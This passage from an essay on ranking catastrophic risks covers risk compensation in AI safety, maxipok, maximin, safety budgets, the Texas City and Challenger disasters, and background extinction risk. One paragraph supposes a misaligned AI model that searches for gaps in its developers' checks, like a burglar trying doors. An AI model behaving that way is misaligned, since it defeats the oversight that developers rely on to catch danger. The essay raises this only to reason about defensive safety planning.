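- C is capabilities, meaning how powerful the AI is or how widely the laboratory deploys it. The laboratory chooses C after seeing S.
- P is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. It rises with S and falls with C.
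- k is how much better the laboratory considers life without AI than a catastrophe.

The laboratory counts a catastrophe as 0 and survival as C + k, so it tries to maximise P × (C + k). In the simplest version, P = e^(−C/S). A small increase in C then raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The laboratory stops when these are equal, which gives

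C = S − k and P = e^(k/S − 1)

or C = 0 and P = 1 if S is less than k.

If k is zero, P is e^(−1), or about 37%, no matter how much safety work anyone does, because the laboratory pushes capabilities far enough to cancel the entire safety gain. This happens only if the laboratory considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe and always has something to gain from greater capabilities.

If k is positive, as it would be for most people, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, because a laboratory that would otherwise have held back decides to go ahead. Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

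The picture changes if capabilities have an upper limit. Suppose that k is 10 and the laboratory can't usefully raise C above 40:

| Safety work, S | Capabilities chosen, C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 45 | 35 | 46% |
| 100 | 40 | 67% |
| 400 | 40 | 90% |

As safety work increases from 45 to 100 units, the laboratory raises C from 35 to 40. If C had stayed at 35, the chance of survival would have reached 70%, so the increase in C cancels only a small part of the gain. Beyond that point the laboratory cannot compensate any further, so additional safety work has its full benefit. In the same way, once planes were safe enough for people to use widely, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight.

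Trammell thinks partial compensation is probably the usual case. Researchers who have measured the effects of safety efforts usually find some benefit. A laboratory also takes time to react, and the risk is lower until it does.

The effect occurs only if a laboratory is holding back out of fear. In 2024 Trammell thought such fear was restraining developers very little, but expected it to matter more as AI became more powerful. It now seems to affect at least some releases. Anthropic gives the public only Fable, the filtered version of its model, which suggests that the filters helped make a public release acceptable to the company. This fits the first half of Trammell's argument, but it doesn't show that the wider release cancelled the filters' benefit.

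People who do safety work can try to limit the effect. Trammell suggests concentrating on systems that a laboratory would deploy anyway, and combining safety work with a legal cap on capabilities. Testing can also help if it reveals that a system is more dangerous than the laboratory had thought.

Guest and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "dangerous valley", which arises because a developer does not pay for all the harm it may cause. Suppose deploying a system would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit everyone else by $1 billion. An accident would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $5 billion. The developer gains on average from deployment if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% therefore leads the developer to release a system with an expected loss of $10 billion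 and benefits of only $2 billion. If the work continues until the chance is 1%, the release is worthwhile. A regulator that could block the release until then would avoid the valley, as would a rule that made the developer pay the full cost of an accident.

Competition may strengthen these effects, because a developer that slows down can lose to one that does not. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a tool for exploring a model of such a race. In the model, a safety breakthrough may fail to make AI safer, and risk compensation is one reason.

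### Extinction and extreme suffering

Some philosophers and researchers question the assumption behind all these cases, that preventing human extinction is good, side effects aside. If humanity survives, it may spread through space and create far more minds than have ever lived, including digital ones. Some of those minds might suffer terribly, through cruelty, war or indifference, so preventing extinction could allow an outcome even worse than extinction. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on the subject, argued in 2011 that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering.

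Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of one dominated by suffering. Survival has positive expected value only if the bad future is less than 99 times as bad as the good one is good. If the chance of the bad future is 10%, the limit falls to 9 times. Part of the disagreement is therefore about probabilities that nobody can reliably estimate.

The rest is about values, and better forecasts would not settle it. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering will reach a negative answer at almost any probability. Others think it is no loss if happy people never exist, which removes most of the value of the good future from the calculation. On nearly any view, though, extinction would be a terrible harm to the people alive at the time.

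Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that reducing the risk of extinction has positive expected value. They expected future people to care at least somewhat about others and to use their growing power to act on that concern. Survivors could also learn more and decide not to colonise space, an option that extinction would remove. If humans disappeared, some other civilisation might take their place and behave no better.

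Their most useful point for setting priorities is that measures against extinction usually also affect the quality of the future. The argument from suffering assumes that survival becomes more likely while that quality stays the same. This may be roughly true of deflecting an asteroid. But preventing a nuclear war would also avoid a damaged and more hostile world, and a misaligned AI that killed everyone might itself go on to create minds that suffer. Attempts at alignment could still go wrong, however, and Tomasik has warned that an AI with almost the right goals might cause more suffering than one with no interest in minds at all.

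People who give priority to preventing suffering generally oppose attempts to make extinction more likely, because they may be wrong about ethics, others would resist them, and a failed attempt could leave a more violent world. Many work on preventing cruelty or conflict between advanced AI systems, which would improve the future without making extinction more likely. They and people who give priority to preventing extinction can therefore agree on much of what to do, even if they never agree on whether preventing extinction is good overall.

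### Sorting the cases by evidence

| Trade-off | Main kind of evidence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work and risk-taking | Formal model, with analogies from driving and racing | How much fear of accidents restrains AI developers |
| Central control and tyranny | Historical analogy with coups and police states | Whether AI can replace the people a coup depends on |
| Asteroid deflection | Measured impact rates on one side, conjecture on the other | The chance of misuse, and the effect on nuclear war |
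| Alignment and misuse | Conjecture, with some support from current models | Who will control an AGI |
| Extinction and suffering | Conjecture | The chance of a terrible future, and how to value it |

A formal model is not necessarily better evidence than history. Trammell's equations show under what conditions safety work can backfire, but they contain no data about any laboratory. The history of coups is real, but it comes from a world in which soldiers were human. Asteroids are the only case in which scientists have measured one of the two risks well, and even there Baum could not determine the net effect. Baum returned to the risk of conflict in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (2021), and GCRI, in its account of that work, describes an acute shortage of analysis that covers several catastrophic risks together.

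Risk compensation is probably the easiest of the five to test. Researchers could compare what AI companies released, and to whom, before and after each major improvement in safeguards. If access widened soon after each improvement and serious incidents did not fall, that would be evidence that the companies were offsetting the safety gains by taking more risk.

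## The case for putting the worst risk first

Even someone who judges a safety portfolio only by its expected loss may have good reasons to put the worst risk first. Whether those reasons apply depends on the hazards, especially on how much of the total harm comes from rare events.

### When rare events cause most of the harm

Larger disasters are usually rarer than smaller ones, but how much rarer varies widely. For example, an invented country might face two hazards. An event that kills ten times as many people is one fifth as likely with the first hazard and one twentieth as likely with the second.

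| Deaths in one event | First hazard: frequency | Expected deaths a year | Second hazard: frequency | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | every year | 10 | every year | 10 |
| 100 | 1 year in 5 | 20 | 1 year in 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25 | 40 | 1 in 400 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 80 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 625 | 160 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | **310** | | **about 19** |

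The largest event accounts for just over half of the expected loss from the first hazard and about 3% of the expected loss from the second. Statisticians call the first kind of distribution heavy-tailed. Here, the rare events do most of the harm if an event with ten times the deaths is less than ten times as rare.

Historical records are a poor guide to a heavy-tailed hazard. In more than a third of centuries, this country would have no event that killed more than 1,000 people. A planner who relied on records from such a century would estimate about 70 deaths a year, less than a quarter of the true figure, and would spend far too little on the largest events.

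In the forest fire records that Newman and colleagues used, for example, large fires are common enough that the few largest burn most of the land. The opposite is true in the invented town below the dam, where the expected loss from the dam is only a twentieth of that from the river.

The argument's weak point is that it depends on where the tail ends. If the pattern in the table continued to events with a million deaths, that extra row would add 320 expected deaths a year and double the total, even though no such event is on record. Anyone who puts the worst case first on these grounds has to show that the tail is heavy and say where it stops. Even then, a heavy tail shows only where the harm is. Whether the worst case should get most or even all of the effort depends on how much the next unit of effort would achieve there.

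### The explosion at Texas City

Managers who watch only for common accidents can miss the risk of a rare disaster. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid and a falling level, when the liquid had actually reached 158 feet. The tower overflowed into a disposal drum of an outdated 1950s design, whose stack opened to the air. Liquid sprayed out of the top and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 contractors, who were working in and around temporary trailers as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured 180 other people.

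Refineries distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP judged its refineries largely by their injury rates, and the rate at Texas City was very low. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), relying on these rates gave the company a misleading picture of process safety. BP's rate counted a death the same as an injury such as a sprained ankle, and the official American rate left out deaths.

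The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by James Baker, found the same mistake at company level. BP had greatly improved personal safety at its five American refineries and took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which created "a false sense of confidence". An investigator for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) said that managers had tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005, but mostly by preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while process safety kept getting worse. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the Board found that this had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes.

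Good injury figures were only part of the cause. BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999 and set a target of another 25% for 2005. In 2002 its engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. There were also plenty of warnings. Twenty-three workers had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, and the same stack had released flammable material eight times. A staff survey in 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and a safety plan for 2005 listed a death at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. Some people must therefore have seen the danger despite the good injury figures, but those figures may have made it easier for senior managers to discount.

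Regulators made the opposite mistake before Three Mile Island, when they fixated on the extreme case. The two accidents suggest that neglecting that case is just as real a failure.

The industry's remedy was a 2010 standard for measuring process safety separately from injuries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. This approach doesn't require estimating the probability of an explosion. BP now tracks events and conditions such as leaks, fires and overdue inspections. These are much more common than major explosions, so a refinery can learn from them before an explosion happens. The Board also wanted OSHA to require companies to review how budget cuts and staff reductions affect safety, but OSHA had not done so by March 2025.

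### Losses without recovery

The oil industry could learn from Texas City because it survived, but human extinction would leave nobody to recover or learn from the mistake.

Suppose a disease kills 1% of the population every year, and births make up the loss. Another hazard has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The two cause the same number of expected deaths in the first year. After a century, the society with the disease still exists, but a society facing the other hazard has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of having survived. A planner who counts only this year's deaths would treat the two as equally bad, while one who also counts the loss of every later generation would give the second hazard much higher priority.

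Irreversibility also changes how people can prepare. Engineers usually correct their estimates by watching things fail, but they can't do this with a risk that can occur only once. They have to rely on theory, near misses and similar but smaller accidents, and act before the evidence is complete.

This argument applies only to disasters that people could not recover from. A dam collapse would be horrifying, but it is an ordinary hazard because the survivors could rebuild the town and build a better dam. Some safeguards are also hard to undo. A world government that took permanent control to prevent a catastrophe might leave people no way to correct that decision. Concern about irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer safeguards that people can later withdraw.

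### Opponents who look for the weakest point

A low probability of a disaster happening by chance is reassuring only if nobody is trying to cause it. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors, ten of which don't lock, and a caretaker repairs nine of the ten. If the wind blows against one door at random, the repairs cut the chance that it opens from 1% to 0.1%. A burglar with time to try 500 doors would almost certainly have got in before the repairs and still has a 50% chance afterwards, while one who can try every door gets in either way.

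Making weak points rare reduces failures that happen by chance, but a capable opponent can exploit any weak point it finds. Cryptographers therefore assume that somebody is intercepting every message, even though this is rarely true. A method that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions.

People who work on AI safety face both kinds of problem. A misaligned model that looked for gaps in its developers' checks would be like the burglar, so blocking most of its options might achieve little. But the training process that produces a model is not aimed at producing a dangerous one. If only a small share of the models that training could produce are dangerous, developers have good reason to be reassured, at least until they happen to get one of those models. Assuming the worst makes sense when a misaligned model is looking for gaps, but that doesn't justify assuming the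 worst about training too.

The argument also requires a real opponent with the means to search. A method that is slow, visible and hard to aim may appeal to nobody, as Founders Pledge said of asteroid weapons.

Even when there is an opponent, the most feared attack may not deserve all the effort. Suppose an attack on a stadium would kill 100 people and one on a railway station would kill 60. Guards could reduce the stadium deaths to 60, but adding more guards there would then achieve nothing, because an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would choose the station. After that, the defenders have to improve both. Planning for an opponent in this way tends to spread protection over several weak points rather than concentrate it on one scenario.

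### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure could be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This follows from expected loss:

lowest probability worth attention = smallest expected loss worth attention ÷ harm if it happens

If the invented town investigates every risk that causes at least 0.1 expected deaths a year, an ice storm that would kill one person qualifies if its yearly chance is at least 1 in 10, and a dam collapse that would kill 10,000 qualifies if its yearly chance is at least 1 in 100,000.

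Price concludes that the burden of proof should be unequal. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. When a false reassurance could lead to billions of deaths, people who want to dismiss the risk need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it.

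The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows what happens when managers reverse the burden of proof. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals, had warned of a catastrophic failure six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather in the forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. The seals failed and all seven crew died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two craft in 135 flights, much closer to the engineers' estimate.

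Price admits that AI is a less clear case. The *Challenger* engineers were warning about a system they had designed, whereas leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. But if qualified people disagree, it is hard to be confident that the probability of extinction is close to zero, as someone would have to be to dismiss the risk confidently.

Price bases an acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls this rate a very crude upper limit for a technology that could kill everyone. The comparison is loose, because an airline repeats its risk on every flight and extinction can happen only once. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 expected deaths, fewer than occur on the world's roads in a day. Such a risk deserves attention, but it would come first only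 if we gave great weight to future generations or if it were much more probable.

A low bar also admits many weak claims, because anyone can make a story worse by adding more victims. Price's answer is to listen to experts, which helps unless the hazard is so new that nobody has relevant experience. Price wants the same community to work on AI's short-term and long-term risks together, and doesn't argue for attending only to the worst case.

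### Maxipok and the size of the future

Nick Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do good impartially should give priority to maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe such as extinction or permanent tyranny. He calls this rule maxipok.

The argument for the rule comes from the possible size of the future. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of ordinary length. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save

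10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million expected lives. No ordinary safety programme could compete with that.

The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, which some philosophers reject. It also assumes that humanity will go on surviving once the present danger has passed. If every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect only about nine more centuries. At a billion lives a century, the same reduction in risk saves about 90 expected lives instead of 100 million. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who thinks the present danger is temporary. In practice, nobody could tell whether a project had lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million or raised it by the same amount.

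### Futures between good and ruined

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects maxipok. Its main example is a world where small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the whole future by 5%.

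Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the world government. Then

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

If the future is worth 100 without the government and 95 with it, the change is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Maxipok counts only the first term, so it recommends the government even though the future becomes worse on average. In this example the government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

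The second term would hardly matter if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that something like it may hold because many reasonably good civilisations might improve over time until they approached the best one. Forethought replies that a future dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

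Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, so most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But suffering seems to have no such limit, so futures could still range from good to extremely bad. A third defence is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, so only futures close to the best are worth much. Forethought is undecided about this, but points out that groups with different values might divide space between them. If half went to people who used it well, the future would have about half of its possible value, which falls between ruin and success.

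Milder changes must also last to rival extinction in importance. Forethought thinks they could, because advanced AI systems could copy themselves exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely. It thinks some set of values or institutions is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out. As an alternative to maxipok, it proposes working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, which includes reducing existential risk.

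Readers raised several objections in the discussion below *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument. One pointed out that Bostrom had called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so a counterexample can't refute it. The proper test is whether another rule would lead people to better choices more often. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that move civilisation away from the best outcomes may destroy more than 90% of its value. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers. Another reader thought that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out, so avoiding extinction before the division would again matter most.

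The most practical objection was that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent.

The world government example shows that maxipok can recommend a harmful safeguard, and the objections do not refute this. But its figures are invented, and a single example cannot show how often real choices are like this. Maxipok seems most reliable for measures that reduce the risk of extinction and change little else, such as tracking asteroids, and least reliable for measures that concentrate power.

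### When maximin is reasonable

All these arguments use probabilities, even if only rough ones. The maximin rule, which looks only at each option's worst outcome, is for people who have none. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue about how people would design a fair society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Rawls said plainly that it was not a good general guide to uncertain choices. He thought it made sense under three conditions:

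- people cannot estimate the probabilities, or have very little reason to trust their estimates
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin makes choices depend entirely on remote possibilities. Suppose a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, and would have to fly there the next day to take the second. Because the plane might crash, a New Yorker who follows maximin must take the bad job, however small the chance of a crash. Anyone who always followed the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

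This is a decisive objection to maximin as a rule for everyday life, but Rawls had not proposed it as one. The New Yorker has a good estimate of the chance of a crash and cares a lot about the better job, so the example does not meet the first two conditions. Harsanyi's deeper disagreement was with the first condition. He held that a rational person can always assign some probability, even if it is only a guess. If he is right, maximin is never needed.

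The same dispute continues over the precautionary principle, which broadly says that people should guard against a serious threat without waiting for proof of it. Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, because each one carries risks. After Fukushima, for example, both running Japan's reactors and closing them could lead to deaths, so a government that refused to take any risks would have had to reject both. Sunstein says that in practice people avoid this contradiction by noticing some risks and overlooking others.

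The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He kept Rawls's three conditions and added that the outcomes must be realistic, so a planner can't keep inventing worse disasters. His version avoids Sunstein's objection when one option is acceptable and the others are not. If every option has a realistic and intolerable worst outcome, the third condition doesn't distinguish between them, and a planner can't use the principle to choose.

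Few cases in safety policy meet all four conditions. The natural risk from asteroids fails the first, because astronomers have a fairly good estimate of how often large ones hit the Earth. Forethought's world government fails the second, because people would give up freedoms they value highly. Nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids fail the third, because both having them and not having them could end in catastrophe.

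The second condition causes the most trouble. If a precaution requires giving up little that anyone cares about, people hardly need a special principle to justify it, and if it requires giving up a lot, the principle doesn't apply. Gardiner's version is most useful between these cases, when a precaution requires little sacrifice but its opponents demand a reliable probability before they will act. The instruction that the Babcock & Wilcox engineer asked for before Three Mile Island was such a precaution. It would have cost almost nothing, and nobody needed the exact chance of a stuck valve to see that it was worth sending.

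## Dividing a safety budget across hazards

Sending the instruction that the Babcock & Wilcox engineer wanted would have cost so little that it would have taken nothing away from other safety work. But most safeguards compete for money and staff, so somebody has to decide how much each hazard gets.

### The equal-margin rule

A planner with a fixed budget should put the next dollar wherever it lowers expected loss the most. Each extra dollar spent on a hazard usually achieves less than the one before, because people use the cheapest and most effective measures first, so another hazard eventually becomes the better use of the next dollar. In the best division, the next dollar would lower expected loss by the same amount on every hazard that gets any money, so moving a dollar between them would gain nothing.

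Suppose hazards A and B have expected losses of 100 and 40, and spending x units on a hazard reduces its loss from L to

L × e^(−kx)

where k measures how well the hazard responds to spending. If k is 0.1 for both, each unit removes about a tenth of whatever loss remains, so the next unit achieves the same on both when their remaining losses are equal. If A gets a units and B gets b, this means

100 × e^(−0.1a) = 40 × e^(−0.1b)

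Taking logarithms gives a − b = 10 × ln 2.5, or about 9.2. With a budget of 20 units, A should therefore get 14.6 and B 5.4.

| Division of 20 units | Loss from A | Loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 13.5 | 40 | 53.5 |
| Even split | 36.8 | 14.7 | 51.5 |
| 14.6 on A, 5.4 on B | 23.3 | 23.3 | 46.5 |
| All on B | 100 | 5.4 | 105.4 |

Spending the whole budget on A, the worse hazard, leaves about 15% more loss than the best division. The last unit spent on A reduces the loss by only 1.4, while the first unit spent on B would have reduced it by 3.8. But neglecting A would be much worse, as the last row shows.

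Concentration is right when even the last unit on A achieves more than the first unit on B would. Here that means

100 × e^(−0.1 × 20) > L_B

so A should get everything if B's loss is below 13.5. In general, A's loss has to be more than e², or about 7.4, times B's. This threshold depends on the budget. With 10 units it falls to 2.7, and with 40 it rises to about 55, so a small fund has more reason to specialise than a national government does. A small fund can also put all its money into one hazard without unbalancing the overall portfolio, if other funders have neglected that hazard.

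The rule can fail when a partly built safeguard is useless. Suppose each hazard needs a wall that costs 20 units, removes the hazard's whole loss once finished and does nothing before then. Splitting the money leaves two half-built walls and a loss of 140, while finishing the wall against A reduces the loss to 40.

### When precautions take a large share of income

The town below the dam can add up its expected losses and treat each measure separately, because spending a million dollars hardly changes how rich the townspeople are. A society's precautions against global catastrophes might cost so much more that paying for one leaves people noticeably poorer, which makes it more painful to pay for the next.

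Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, illustrate this with two catastrophes that will certainly happen unless people act. Consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services, is 1 today and would be 1 at a later date. Each catastrophe halves the later amount. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption at both dates. The example measures welfare as

−(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later)

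| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either of two catastrophes while the other remained. If averting each one costs 35%, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the best choice is to avert only one. After people pay for the first project, the second is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

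The welfare formula assumes a relative risk aversion of 2. This number, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them when η is 2, and sixteen times as valuable when η is 4.

For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck start with two figures for each: w, the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert it, and τ (tau), the share that averting it would actually cost. They convert these into a benefit and a cost in terms of welfare:

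B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ ((1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …)

Benefits add up while costs multiply, so each project makes the next one harder to justify. A project that costs more than it is worth on its own is never worth funding alongside others. There is no other general shortcut, so a planner may have to compare every combination of projects. For seven catastrophes, there are 128 combinations.

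In one of their examples, the best set of catastrophes to avert leaves out the most serious of the three. Averting that one has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and averting each of the others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

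If society could avert only one hazard, it should choose the first. But a planner who starts there and keeps adding projects as long as the score rises will stop at a score of 1.39 and miss the best choice, which is to avert the second and third together. That takes 36% of consumption, slightly more than the 33% for the first alone, and provides a combined benefit of 1.2 instead of 1.

This result depends partly on treating every project as all or nothing. Martin and Pindyck also consider partial measures. Under one of their cost assumptions, the best plan in this example averts the second and third catastrophes completely and cuts the frequency of the first by about 27%, for a score of 1.42. Under another, each further reduction costs more than the last, and the best plan makes the ratio of extra benefit to extra cost the same for every catastrophe. This is the equal-margin rule, except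 that the required ratio is higher because people are paying for several projects at once.

They then apply the method to seven real dangers:

| Catastrophe | Expected number per century | Cost | Worth if η = 2 | Avert? | Worth if η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4 | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
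| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 17 | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14 | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Every project is worth more than it costs, but society should carry out only five of them if η is 2 and four if η is 4. The climate catastrophe is both the rarest event on the list and the most severe, with an expected fall in consumption of 20%, compared with 3% for bioterrorism. Whether society should try to avert it depends on how averse people are to very bad outcomes, so the decision rests on values as much as on facts about the climate.

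Martin and Pindyck call their inputs rough, and some, such as the frequency of nuclear terrorism, are subjective guesses. Their model also assumes that catastrophes happen independently, at known and constant rates, and that society survives each one. They treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to a fall in consumption at least five times as large. If η is 1, or if both catastrophes and precautions affect the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, the projects are no longer interdependent and the ordinary test, which judges each one separately, works.

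It also works for a few small projects, but many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose society faces a long list of dangers, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should avert only about 17 of them if η is 2, and only six if η is 4.

### How other risks change the value of removing one

In the example with two catastrophes, people would give up 40% of consumption to avert one while the other remained. If the other did not exist, they would give up only 33%, so a project costing 35% would not be worthwhile. The remaining risk, called background risk, lowers the value of protection by leaving people with less to lose, but it also makes each remaining dollar more valuable to them. In Martin and Pindyck's model, background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe if η is above 1.

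The opposite happens with extinction. If a 10% risk of extinction is the only one, removing it raises the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, a gain worth 0.10 of the future. If a separate 50% risk remains, removing the 10% risk raises the chance of survival only from 45% to 50%, a gain worth 0.05. Nobody is left to benefit from other protection after an extinction, whereas the survivors of an ordinary catastrophe are poorer but still benefit from any protection they have.

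Removing extinction risks together is therefore worth more than the sum of removing each alone. In this example, removing the 10% risk alone is worth 0.05 and removing the 50% risk alone is worth 0.45, but removing both is worth 0.55. There is also some reason to start with the largest risk, because cutting the 50% risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points, while cutting the 10% risk by one point raises it by 0.5.

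The philosopher David Thorstad used this reasoning to challenge a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of human extinction from biological causes by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that if humanity avoided extinction, its population would be ten billion for another million years. Under one of their three methods of estimating the risk, the programme would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved.

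Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that other dangers could end that future anyway. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, or to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in the present century. If the total risk is 1% a century, the original figure hardly changes unless the programme's effect is also limited to this century, which makes the cost between $1,800 and $5,000. By comparison, the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

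People who describe the world as full of grave dangers therefore weaken the case for removing any one of them, unless they expect the danger to pass. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related argument that the risk of extinction leads people to discount the future, which reduces their incentive to prevent extinction.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* rejects Thorstad's conclusion. As with maxipok, the answer depends largely on whether the danger will pass. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. A 1% chance that the risk soon falls low enough for people to survive another 10,000 centuries would add 100 expected centuries. The value of preventing extinction then depends mainly on a small probability that nobody can measure.

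Background risk matters less to someone who works on the largest danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that humanity could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. That implies a risk of very roughly 0.3% to 3% a century from everything except AI. The paper puts the risk from AI several orders of magnitude higher. If this is right, the danger from AI greatly reduces the value of preventing other catastrophes, but they hardly reduce the value of making AI safe.

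The existence of a larger danger does not make it acceptable to add a new one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls the claim that it does the "argument of dominant risk", and objects that an unavoidable natural risk does not usually justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

A similar effect changes how people look after their health. Somebody likely to die soon of one disease gains little from avoiding another. When a public programme removes the first danger, that person has more reason to guard against the rest, so the programme may save more lives than its effect on the target disease suggests. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (*Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, 1999) argue that evaluations miss this benefit when they count only deaths from the target disease. An earlier working paper, *Health investment complementarities under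 competing risks* (1997), found evidence of this benefit in data from the United Nations' immunisation programme, among causes of death linked by behaviour but not by biology.

*Private Health Investments Under Competing Risks* found the same pattern in Senegal. After public campaigns against malaria, household health spending in malarious regions caught up with spending elsewhere, and parents also sought more care for other diseases, such as diarrhoea. This effect is the opposite of risk compensation. But the economist Chang showed that under some conditions, spending on one health risk can replace spending on another.

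### What experts can and cannot rank

All these calculations need estimates of probability and harm, and for new technologies these come mainly from expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2026 survey of 272 experts, is the most detailed for AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

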